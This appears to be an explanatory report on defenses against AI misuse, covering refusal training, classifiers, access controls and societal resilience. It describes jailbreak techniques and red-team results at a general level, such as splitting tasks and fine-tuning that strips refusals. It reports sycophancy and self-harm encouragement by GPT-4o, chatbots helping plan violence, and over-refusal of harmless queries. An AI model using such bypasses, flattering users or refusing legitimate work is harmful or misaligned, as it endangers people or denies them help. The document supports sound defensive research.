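# Model refusals and societal hardening as joint defenses against AI misuse

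## The layers of defense against AI misuse

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person to cause harm. Examples include having a chatbot write scam letters and asking it how to turn a pathogen into a weapon. The term excludes cases where an AI system pursues harm of its own accord, which raise different problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, calls misuse "malicious use" and includes in it fraud with fabricated media, political manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons.

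Developers try to prevent misuse at the source. They use refusal training to teach a model to decline requests it classifies as harmful, and each such response is called a refusal. They also use filters to scan what users type and what the model returns, and they monitor accounts for signs of abuse. Access controls are rules and checks that determine who may use a model, for what and under what monitoring. Together, these measures make up a model's safeguards.

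Societal hardening adds protections outside the model that make attacks harder, less damaging or quicker to recover from, whichever model the attacker uses. For example, a company that requires a second proof of identity at login makes a stolen password less useful. A DNA manufacturer can screen its orders for dangerous sequences, and a hospital with its own generators can keep running during an attack on the power grid.

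Much of the literature uses the terms "adaptation" or "resilience" instead. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or how they spread, and resilience as a society's capacity to do this. The paper borrows from climate policy the distinction between cutting emissions, which reduces warming at its source, and adapting to the warming that still happens.

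*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a newsletter post by one of the paper's authors, describes an older precedent, the car. Road deaths began to fall around 1970, although the number of vehicles kept growing and cars had not become slower. Seatbelts, airbags and crumple zones made crashes less deadly, while speed limits, safety campaigns and changed attitudes to drunk driving also helped. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because cars had been on the roads for more than half a century by then, and the post's author expects AI to spread much faster and into many more areas of life.

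### Closed and open-weight models

A developer's options for dealing with misuse depend on how it has released the model. A language model's abilities lie in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output for a given input. The weights of a closed model stay on the servers of its developer or a licensed host, and users can reach the model only through an app, a website, or a programming interface (API) that lets other software send it requests. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues describe finer gradations, from models that never leave the company to releases that include the training data and code, but the most important distinction for misuse is whether the public can download the weights.

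Everything a user asks of a closed model passes through machines that the developer or host controls, so staff can look for patterns of abuse, close an account, add a filter or take the model offline. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) gives an example of how this control allows a developer to correct a fault. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. That August, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which, by the paper's count, people were downloading more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If a similar fault had come to light in that model, OpenAI could have posted a corrected version, but it could not have made anyone switch to it or deleted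 the copies already in circulation.

Monitoring also fails, since people can run a downloaded model entirely on their own machines. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which staff of the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI helped to write, acknowledges that once the weights are out, developers cannot observe use, detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. Hosting sites can still take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to many casual users, but a determined user will find a copy elsewhere.

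Safeguards are also easier to remove from open-weight models. Filters are separate programs, so whoever runs the model can leave them out. Refusals are trained into the weights, but fine-tuning (further training, here on a small number of harmful examples) can undo them. Tse and colleagues point out that only one skilled team has to do this, because it can publish the modified model for people who couldn't have made it themselves. They also see a limit at the frontier, where the largest open-weight models need substantial computing power. That limit is partial, because someone who downloads a modified copy needs computing power only to run it, not to retrain it.

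A developer can open a closed model later but cannot reverse the release. Sometimes a leak forces this step. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama appeared online a week after Meta began offering it to researchers on request. A developer that intends to publish a model can widen access in steps, an approach called staged release. With its model GLM-5.3, Z.AI let vetted security partners run tests in controlled settings before it opened the API to others. It published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations, and could still have withheld them until then.

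### The chain from development to impact

Bernardi and colleagues describe a causal chain of five stages to show where each defense acts. Development is when someone builds an AI system with a given capability, and diffusion is when that capability becomes available to various users. Use is when someone employs it in a way that could cause harm. Initial harm is the first harmful event, which in a case of misuse means that the first step in the attacker's plan has succeeded. Impact is the harm that follows from that event, such as deaths, financial losses or damage to national security. Each stage depends on the one before it, so a defense at any stage can reduce the final damage.

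Safeguards, which the paper calls capability-modifying interventions, act on development and diffusion. Refusals belong to development because developers train the model to refuse before releasing it, even though refusals take effect only when a user makes a request. Staged release, API-only access and closing abusive accounts belong to diffusion because they control who gets the capability and how much of it.

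Hardening applies once the capability has spread, and it can also be divided into layers, called avoidance, defense, and remedy. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or less attractive, either by denying the attacker something else the plan requires or by credibly threatening punishment. Bernardi and colleagues count a prison sentence as avoidance, even though it comes long after the crime, because it matters most as a deterrent. Defense, in the paper's narrow sense, lowers the chance that a harmful use succeeds once it is underway. Remedy limits the consequences of the initial harm. In an attack on a city's infrastructure, for instance, software that finds and patches weaknesses is defense, and backup power for the hospitals is remedy.

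Bernardi and colleagues use the chain to sort measures and to help readers think of more. They explicitly make no claim about the merits of the measures they list.

### Spear phishing, stage by stage

The running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive message tailored to one person to obtain a password or other access. The target is an arms manufacturer with secrets on its computers. The example is realistic. According to a Lawfare article, Heiding and colleagues at Harvard University found that language models can pick out targets, collect public information about them, write personal lures and send them at well-chosen moments. The models did this at least as well as people, in a fraction of the time.

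The chain begins when a developer builds a general-purpose model that writes persuasive letters. The defense at this point is training the model to refuse to write phishing emails. Spear phishing is a hard case because a friendly email to an engineer about an upcoming conference looks like office work, and the criminal does not need to mention its purpose. Bengio and colleagues list splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts among the known ways around refusals.

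The developer then releases the model to the public, including the criminal. If the model is available only through an API, the developer can enforce its terms of service and remove the criminal's access. The developer has more evidence of misuse than the model had, because hundreds of personal messages to the staff of one arms company, all generated by the same account, are more suspicious than a single message.

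If the criminal keeps the account or finds another model, the manufacturer can still practice avoidance by making its staff's names and contact details hard to find, because a model cannot tailor messages to people it cannot identify.

Some messages will still go out. The initial harm occurs if an employee falls for one and the criminal gets into the system, so the defense is to make that less likely. The company can train its staff to recognize such messages and install tools that flag suspicious ones. It can also restrict the most sensitive files to a few people and require even them to get a colleague's approval, so that deceiving one employee is not enough to reach those files.

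If the criminal does obtain the files and sells them to a foreign state, that state may copy the weapon or learn how to exploit its weaknesses, and people may die. The harm can still be limited, but this takes preparation in advance. The company can keep false and misleading documents among the real ones so that the buyer doesn't know which to trust. Documents also often make little sense without the unwritten knowledge of the people who produced them, so governments can make it less attractive for the company's engineers to work for the buyer.

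*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* reworks the example as an ordinary financial scam, for which the later measures are different: laws that the authorities visibly enforce, better spam filters, and insurance or compensation for victims. How far a defense can rely on remedy depends on the kind of harm, since compensation can give a scam victim the money back, but nothing can give an arms manufacturer its secrets back.

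The rule that a colleague must approve access works equally well against a message written by a closed model, an open-weight model or a human con artist. A refusal protects the manufacturer only if the criminal uses the model that refuses. But one developer can add refusals for all of its users at once, whereas hardening requires every manufacturer to protect itself, and many will be slow or careless about it.

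### Why the layers are supposed to work together

Neither model refusals nor societal hardening is reliable alone. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that skilled attackers could get past a model's safeguards about half the time within ten attempts, even as safeguards were improving. Some developers also release models with no safeguards. Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence of how well most hardening measures work against AI-enabled harms. They report that plans for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, while other measures have barely begun. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes resilience as a pillar of risk management but warns that preparing for unforeseen incidents is difficult.

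Engineers answer this sort of problem with defense in depth, which means using several independent protections so that one can fail without disaster. The view examined here holds that no layer is enough by itself. It adds that refusals and access controls can hold a dangerous capability back for a while, and that hardening must be ready when the capability spreads. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) calls much the same idea the "defender's window".

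A version of this view is also found among open-weight developers. Tse and colleagues argue that whether a release is acceptable should depend on society's resilience, as well as on the model's capabilities, who might abuse it and the settings in which it will run. On their account, a model that is too dangerous to publish in a poorly prepared society can be acceptable in a better prepared one.

Open-weight models also create the main difficulty for the view. If one of them matches a closed model on the dangerous task in question, and not merely on general benchmarks, an attacker can use it even if the closed model refuses. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, thinks attackers are unlikely to rely much on closed models in any case, since dedicated teams watch those and block abuse, while open-weight models trail by only a few months and lose their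 refusals with a little retraining. Saxe concludes that closed models with strong hacking abilities should be widely available, under monitoring, so that defenders have the best tools.

That conclusion assumes that attackers can switch as easily as Saxe expects, but some may lack the skill, hardware or patience. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) therefore asks anyone who claims that a restriction gains time to name the groups it affects, the substitutes available to each, and the protection that can be in place by a given date. For refusals, this means asking whom they still stop or slow down once an equally capable model is free to download, and whether that benefit outweighs the harm to defenders who are also refused.

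## How refusals and access controls withhold a capability

When someone asks a closed model for help making a chemical weapon, several checks can prevent a useful answer, and others run after an answer is sent. Services differ in which checks they run and in what order. This section uses Anthropic's checks as its main example because the company, which develops the Claude models, has described them in some detail.

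### The path of a request

The service first checks the account. A developer can make users register and pay, and can reserve some models for customers it has vetted. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company released one underlying model in two forms that June. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with heavy safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer, went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Vetting limits who can use Mythos 5, but a would-be poisoner with a valid payment card looks like any other Fable 5 customer. Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals. The company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

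Next, the prompt goes through an input filter, usually a classifier, which is a smaller AI system that sorts text into allowed and disallowed. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the company writes rules in ordinary language and uses them to generate artificial training examples. For instance, the rules permit help with college chemistry homework but forbid help with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled class under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the classifier flags a prompt, the service can block the request or, as with Fable 5, hand it to a less capable model. An input filter can stop a plainly worded request before the main model writes anything, but it does worse with prompts that seem harmless until the model starts to answer.

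If the prompt gets through, the model may still refuse. Refusals stop many people who simply ask, but on their own they are weak against skilled users. In Anthropic's automated tests with advanced bypass attempts, the model's own training blocked only 14 percent of the attempts. Adding filters around the model cut the share that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent.

An output filter checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it short. Some answers look harmless unless they are read alongside the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced Anthropic's separate input and output filters with a single one that checks each answer together with its prompt. Testers who tried to break the new system found about half as many serious vulnerabilities per thousand queries, although that rate is based on only two vulnerabilities,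 compared with 13 in the older system. Filtering also took about 50 percent more computing.

After a conversation, automated tools and staff can search the log for patterns like the spear phisher's hundreds of messages and close the account. Such monitoring cannot take back an answer the user has already read, and its effect depends on how people respond to a warning. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a case in which a shooter allegedly used ChatGPT to plan an attack. OpenAI did not contact local police, although its safety team had recommended doing so. It is hard to tell from outside how many dangerous users monitoring catches. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests leading models, lists detection and bans among developers' safeguards but gives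 no figures for them.

Filtering raises computing costs and frustrates users whose harmless queries are refused. Anthropic's first filters increased computing costs by 23.7 percent and refused an additional 0.38 percent of harmless queries. The later system starts with a probe, a classifier that needs very little computing because it reads calculations the main model makes anyway, and passes only suspicious exchanges to a filter that uses more. Anthropic says this system adds about 1 percent more computing and wrongly flags 0.05 percent of harmless queries. Even at that rate, a million harmless exchanges would produce 500 false alarms. If ten malicious exchanges were among them and the filter caught all ten, about 98 percent of the alarms would still concern innocent users, so a single alarm is poor grounds for a ban.

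False alarms also affect some users more than others, which an average doesn't show. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the first version, reports a false-alarm rate of 1.5 percent on general chemistry questions and 26 percent on expert-level ones, so until filters improve, a working chemist will get far more refusals than a student. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so better filters may reduce the problem.

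### How a model learns to refuse

Refusal training starts with examples. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model prompts together with the answers they want, and training adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. Some prompts are harmful and come with a refusal, while the rest are ordinary and come with a helpful reply. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) expresses the aim as a weighted sum, which training tries to make as small as possible:

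L = α · L(harmful) + (1 − α) · L(benign)

L(harmful) is large when the model gives the desired refusals a low probability, and L(benign) is large when it gives the desired helpful replies a low probability. The developer sets α between 0 and 1. A higher value pushes the model harder toward refusing and may make it less useful.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work finding that making refusals about 5 percent of the training examples is often enough to get safe responses to about 95 percent of toxic prompts. Such results can carry over poorly to users who try to get past the training, as the 14 percent in Anthropic's tests shows.

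Developers then refine the model's behavior using preferences between answers. *RISA* (2026) outlines the method behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. People rank several answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model toward answers that the second model scores highly. If people consistently rank a refusal above a dangerous answer, refusals become more likely, even for prompts that nobody wrote an example for. A later method, Direct Preference Optimization, learns from pairs of better and worse answers and needs no second model. Developers can overdo safety training, and *RISA* summarizes experiments on Llama models in which a small amount of safety data made the models safer but too much led them to refuse harmless prompts.

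Older training also pushed models to either comply fully or refuse, an approach that suits few requests other than plainly harmful ones. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a detailed question about the electrical setup for igniting fireworks, from a user who might be planning a display or building a bomb. OpenAI's o3 model, trained this way, treated the question as innocent and supplied full specifications. GPT-5 withheld the figures and pointed the user to safety standards, manufacturers' data and licensed professionals.

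OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a different reward. The reward penalizes answers that break the company's safety policy, more heavily for worse breaches, and scores the remaining answers on how helpful they are. By OpenAI's measurements, GPT-5 was safer and more helpful than o3, and its unsafe answers were less severe. A professional who needed the firing figures would still have to get them elsewhere.

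### Drawing the line in dual-use fields

The fireworks question is a case of dual use, in which the same information serves harmless and harmful ends. Cybersecurity is full of such cases. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its systems and report the weak points, needs much the same help as a criminal. The difference lies in who is asking and whether the owner has agreed, and a prompt proves neither. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories:

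| Category | Examples | What the filters aim to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) | Block, until the company can better limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
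| Benign use | Fixing known flaws, analyzing logs, training staff | Allow, apart from false alarms |

Anthropic deliberately sets the filter to block a large fraction of low-risk requests, which are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones slip past. It calls this a safety margin. A user who finds a minor bypass may then reach only the material within the margin, which is of little use to an attacker. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It again chose a wider margin for the more capable Fable 5.1, although it now lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities.

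Biology is harder still, because research on a disease can require working with a dangerous pathogen or toxin. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) mentions live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril, which scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. A person with bad intentions can present a dangerous task as such research. At launch, Anthropic redirected almost all biology queries from Fable 5 to a weaker model. An August 2026 update cut these redirections by about 85 percent, which mostly benefited patients, students and clinicians. Questions in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and the company planned to serve professional researchers through trusted access, a separate route for vetted users.

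The four categories and the margins are one company's judgments, and another developer could reasonably draw them differently. The UK AI Security Institute notes that misuse is easier to defend against when few benign uses resemble it, which may help explain why safeguards hold up much better on some subjects than on others.

### How much effort it takes to get past safeguards

A jailbreak is any technique that gets a model to give answers its safeguards should prevent. The most worrying kind is a universal jailbreak, which works across many harmful requests, because an attacker with a long project needs more than one answer. The UK AI Security Institute has its own experts try to find universal jailbreaks and records how long it takes them.

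In one comparison, the institute's experts tried to extract help with biological misuse from two leading systems released six months apart. They needed 10 minutes for the earlier system, using a technique that was already public. The later one took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and they had to invent a new technique. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer. Still, the experts succeeded both times, and they had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested up to the report's publication.

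The gains vary by type of harm and by developer. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies (2025) described one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Across developers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. Davies called hours of effort a pretty rough measure and credited the improvement to targeted investment, since smarter models were not much safer. In a public attack competition, scores on a science benchmark accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in how well models resisted attack.

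Anthropic's newest filters did better against the people the company recruited to break them. Anthropic reports that more than 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts produced one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. But whether attacks succeed depends on who is trying. Paid testers also failed to find a universal jailbreak for an earlier version of the system. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside that program later found some with automated tools and substantial effort.

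Bypassing a filter can also make a model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two bypass techniques to Claude Opus 4 on a set of graduate-level science questions, its accuracy fell from 74 percent to 49 percent with one and to 32 percent with the other. An attacker who bypasses the safeguards may therefore get worse answers than the model normally gives. The size of the drop depended heavily on the technique, though, and a future one might reduce accuracy less.

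In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI compared developers directly in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers assembled 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They also prepared 1,500 attacks, mostly from publicly known components. A computer combined the components at random for 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester chose the combinations for the other 500. The researchers first tried the attacks on small samples of requests, then tested only the successful ones on the full set. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than 75 percent of the requests in at least one field. The table gives the results for the four flagship models of that month.

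| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The last two costs are statistical lower bounds because the team found no jailbreaks in those cases. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary, cautions that the dollar figures measure how hard it is to find a jailbreak with this toolkit, and that finding none does not certify a model as secure. The tests left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which cost more and work better against strong defenses. The failure to find jailbreaks is therefore compatible with the institute's record of breaking every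 system it tried, since the institute's experts could spend hours developing new attacks.

The counts for the two weaker models are probably too low. Timm and colleagues checked their automated graders against 600 answers labeled by people. The graders counted 2.3 percent of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6 percent of the real successes. A newer model also does not always have better safeguards. The expert-chosen attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did about as badly or worse in every other field.

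Most misuse probably begins with someone asking a model for help. Tech Against Terrorism, a nonprofit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, tested that case in a benchmark it published in July 2026. It put almost 2,500 prompts, based on ways terrorists might use AI, to 27 models, with one question and one answer each time. *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports that around a third of the responses gave meaningful uplift beyond what a web search easily finds. The models refused fully in 57 percent of cases. In another 15 percent they opened with a refusal but then supplied the content, so counting refusals alone can mislead.

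The models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or acquiring firearms. Their answers also depended heavily on the purpose the user gave, an instance of the dual-use problem that any user can come across by accident. With the technical content unchanged, the models complied with 17 percent of requests under one stated purpose and 42 percent under another.

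The headline figure of a third does not estimate how often the best-defended closed services fail, because 23 of the 27 models were open-weight, and someone had already removed the refusals from two of those. The first run was in English only and covered 26 of 151 kinds of misuse. Tech Against Terrorism regards its result as a lower bound, because real users can rephrase and ask again. It ranked Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model, as the safest, so among models with their refusals intact, the developer's effort mattered more than whether the model was open-weight or closed.

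Chatbots varied similarly in a separate test of whether they would help users plan violent attacks. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that Meta AI assisted in 97 percent of responses and Perplexity in all of them, while Claude discouraged violence in 76 percent of its responses.

Differences this large weaken the good safeguards too, because someone whom Claude refuses can try Grok. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes what follows as a race between the attacker finding a weak model and the attacker giving up, settling for something less severe, or attracting the attention of security staff. Safeguards make the attacker less likely to win by adding cost and time and by leaving a trail of failed attempts. A model that an expert can break in seven hours may still defeat someone with less skill or patience, though none of these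 tests were designed to measure how many attackers fit that description. The trail is also divided among companies, since each holds only the part that crossed its own servers.

### Repairing a failure

Anthropic could correct Fable 5 after release, as OpenAI had done with GPT-4o. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to the model after Amazon researchers reported a way past its safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the shutdown on the day the order arrived. The company then trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The government lifted its restrictions on June 30, and the model returned the next day.

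The repair left customers without the model for almost three weeks, and the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The classifier also targets one known technique, so the next technique will need its own fix. To learn about new techniques early, Anthropic opened a reporting program for outside researchers and began setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

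When Anthropic tested other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but it suggests that the bypass may have added little danger, because other models already offered much of the same capability.

The company has since proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks in cybersecurity from 0 to 4, with each level several times as serious as the one below. The rating depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. A jailbreak that offers no gain over existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other factors. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that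 became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell that month would rate as serious, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every vulnerability scanner already detects the flaw.

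## Why buying time and hardening society are said to depend on each other

Log4Shell illustrates how a rare capability can become common, a process on which Toner based a general argument in 2025. Once someone has built a model with a dangerous capability, others can build an equal one for less and less money, so no restriction will keep the capability from attackers forever. But catching up takes time, which society can use to prepare.

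### Why restriction wears out

Toner accepts the premises of an argument common among people who work on AI safety. AI systems are improving at coding and science, and at some point they could make it much easier to hack a power grid or release a new pathogen. Some people will try, society cannot reliably stop them, and a single success could kill thousands or even millions. But Toner doubts the usual conclusion that governments must keep such models out of wide circulation permanently, a policy supporters call nonproliferation, a term from nuclear arms control.

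Toner's objection depends on whether a policy targets the frontier or a fixed capability. The frontier is whatever model is the most advanced at the time. Training one costs more every year, so only a few companies can do it, and a government can keep track of them. A fixed capability is a particular ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox in a garage. A terrorist needs only that ability, however much the best models have improved since, and its cost drops quickly once somebody has achieved it. She estimates that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

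Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, had already described the mechanism formally. They write a model's performance p as a function of the money i that its developer spends on computing for training:

p = f(i)

As chips become cheaper and training methods improve, f rises and the same money buys better performance. A fixed level of performance therefore costs less each year, which is called the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Big spenders benefit from the same improvements (the performance effect), so they tend to reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and smaller developers reach them later. The formula covers only the cost of training, though. If a developer publishes its weights, everyone else avoids that cost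 and can have the same capabilities within a day.

Toner uses an imaginary version of nuclear history to show what this does to a policy of permanent restriction. In it, the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb keeps shrinking. At first, inspectors only have to watch mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The inspections become more intrusive and less effective.

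Toner proposes instead that defenders use the lead time, which she calls the adaptation buffer, because they then know what attackers will soon be able to do. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release, and Toner supports their practice of keeping the newest models private for months or years. Researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier, so that preparation starts sooner. When Toner wrote, OpenAI had already judged that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, and she concluded that work on defenses against those threats should begin.

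Refusals belong to the first method, and the buffer depends on them because closed models are not fully private. Companies sell access to these models within weeks or months of training them. If such a model answered every request, attackers would have its capabilities as soon as they had an account, and it would hardly matter that an equivalent open-weight model came later. Skilled testers keep finding jailbreaks, which therefore shorten the buffer for skilled attackers, even if it stays intact for everyone else.

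Toner does not promise that the strategy will work. Several new threats could arrive together, or a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Operators of critical infrastructure may be very hard to reform. She claims only that it is better to make the most of each buffer than to try to make it last forever. She also does not extend the argument to AI systems that escape human control, because societies have long experience of adapting to people misusing new tools but none of adapting to machines more capable than people.

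### The case for nonproliferation

Toner was answering the version of nonproliferation that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They would let a technology spread if it helps defenders more than attackers, and restrict it if it favors attackers and the damage could grow into a catastrophe. They consider restriction debatable when a technology favors attackers but the harm stays local.

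Hendrycks and colleagues think that AI should be restricted both for biology and for attacks on critical infrastructure. An engineered pathogen copies itself while researchers look for a treatment, and many viruses still have no cure. Power and water systems often run software that operators cannot take offline to update, or whose maker has gone out of business, so known holes stay open for years. Defenders have to close every hole, because an attacker needs only one. Hendrycks and colleagues make an exception for programs such as the Chrome browser, which receive frequent updates. The exception means that the balance between attackers and defenders depends partly on how fast defenders can act, which hardening can change.

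Hendrycks and colleagues propose restrictions on chips, model weights and finished models. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, through licenses, inspections and location reporting built into the chips. Developers would protect their weights against terrorists and disloyal employees, although Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible to keep out the most capable foreign intelligence services. Companies would add refusal training, filters and identity checks to the models they sell. An international agreement would ban publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

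The argument for tracking chips is the most vulnerable to Toner's objection. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of more than 95 percent between the computing power used to train a model and its benchmark performance. This is good evidence about who can build the best model, but it doesn't show that reproducing last year's capabilities stays expensive. Toner considers chip controls useless against someone with eight chips in a basement. A ban on publishing weights would lengthen the lead time more directly, but only as long as every developer able to build such a model complied.

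The two sides disagree less than the titles of their works suggest. Toner reads Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting to withhold these capabilities indefinitely, but they end their chapter by conceding that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution to malicious use" and saying that it gives policymakers time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Toner has found that other advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, also mean a temporary delay, of a year or two.

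The two sides still disagree about how much coercion a longer delay justifies and whether defenses can ever become good enough. Each could be right about its main point. If pathogens keep the advantage however long society prepares, and models that help design them keep getting cheaper, then neither restriction nor preparation will be enough. Toner openly accepts that possibility.

### The case that restriction is brittle

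Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, expect much less from restriction. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they call it brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. AI requires no ingredient as hard to get as the enriched uranium in nuclear weapons, and its main techniques are public knowledge. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that widely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. One discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat the restriction everywhere at once, leaving a country that had relied on it with little other protection.

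Kapoor and Narayanan also expect restrictions to grow. A government serious about withholding a capability would have to control open-weight models, then perhaps access to closed ones, and eventually what researchers may publish. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The precedent shows how far such controls can reach, but it is weaker evidence about whether they are justified here, because encryption mainly protects the people who use it, whereas a model that designs pathogens can be used to kill others.

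Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience as a defense and illustrate it with the early internet. It exposed computers to worms (programs that spread from machine to machine), and teenagers could bring down major websites. Companies responded by paying outsiders to report flaws, building safer browsers and operating systems, and getting better at distributing fixes. Governments did not respond by restricting access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers had the advantage for a time and that government help could have reduced the damage.

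In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the same two researchers argued that the dual-use problem makes refusals unsuitable as the main defense. Email filters, browsers and trained employees act at a point where more of the attack is visible. The researchers still credit refusals with hindering casual attackers.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge a weak point in their own proposal, which is that the US government's record on resilience is "underwhelming." They attribute this to the number of participants who can hold it up. Congress has to pass laws and provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and someone has to help thousands of schools, hospitals and utilities improve their defenses. By contrast, a president can restrict a handful of AI companies with one order, and many people find it satisfying that the burden falls on the firms that created the danger. They would still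 rather repair the ordinary process of government than get around it.

This admission weakens their case more than they acknowledge. If a restriction lasts a few months and the government needs years to harden society, the work may be unfinished when the restriction ends, but it would be unfinished without the restriction too. They do accept that limiting access may help in the short run and that testing models before release could give defenders more time. So all three positions are compatible with a short delay followed by better defenses. They differ on how long the delay is likely to last and whether governments can be trusted to use it.

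### Three meanings of "complement"

People who call refusals and hardening complementary may mean that the two stop different attacks, that refusals give hardening time to improve, or that strengthening either one makes it more worthwhile to strengthen the other, which is how economists use the word. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. Bernardi and colleagues, for example, call adaptation a complementary approach because restriction becomes less feasible as more developers build advanced AI. In this argument, hardening covers what restriction misses, which would be true even if strengthening either one made the other less valuable.

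### Whether the two stop different attacks

If two protections fail independently, the chance that an attack gets past both is the product of the chances that it gets past each. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of five safety techniques that each fail one time in a hundred, which would all fail together only once in ten billion times. This calculation does not hold if whatever defeats one technique tends to defeat the rest.

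Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the correction for the case of software. Let b be the chance that a programmer, human or AI, introduces a certain flaw in a given task, and t the chance that a reviewer then misses it. Averaged over all tasks, the chance that a flaw gets past both is:

average of (b × t) = (average of b) × (average of t) + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive when tasks that are hard for the programmer are also hard for the reviewer. Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because some parts of the job were hard for everyone.

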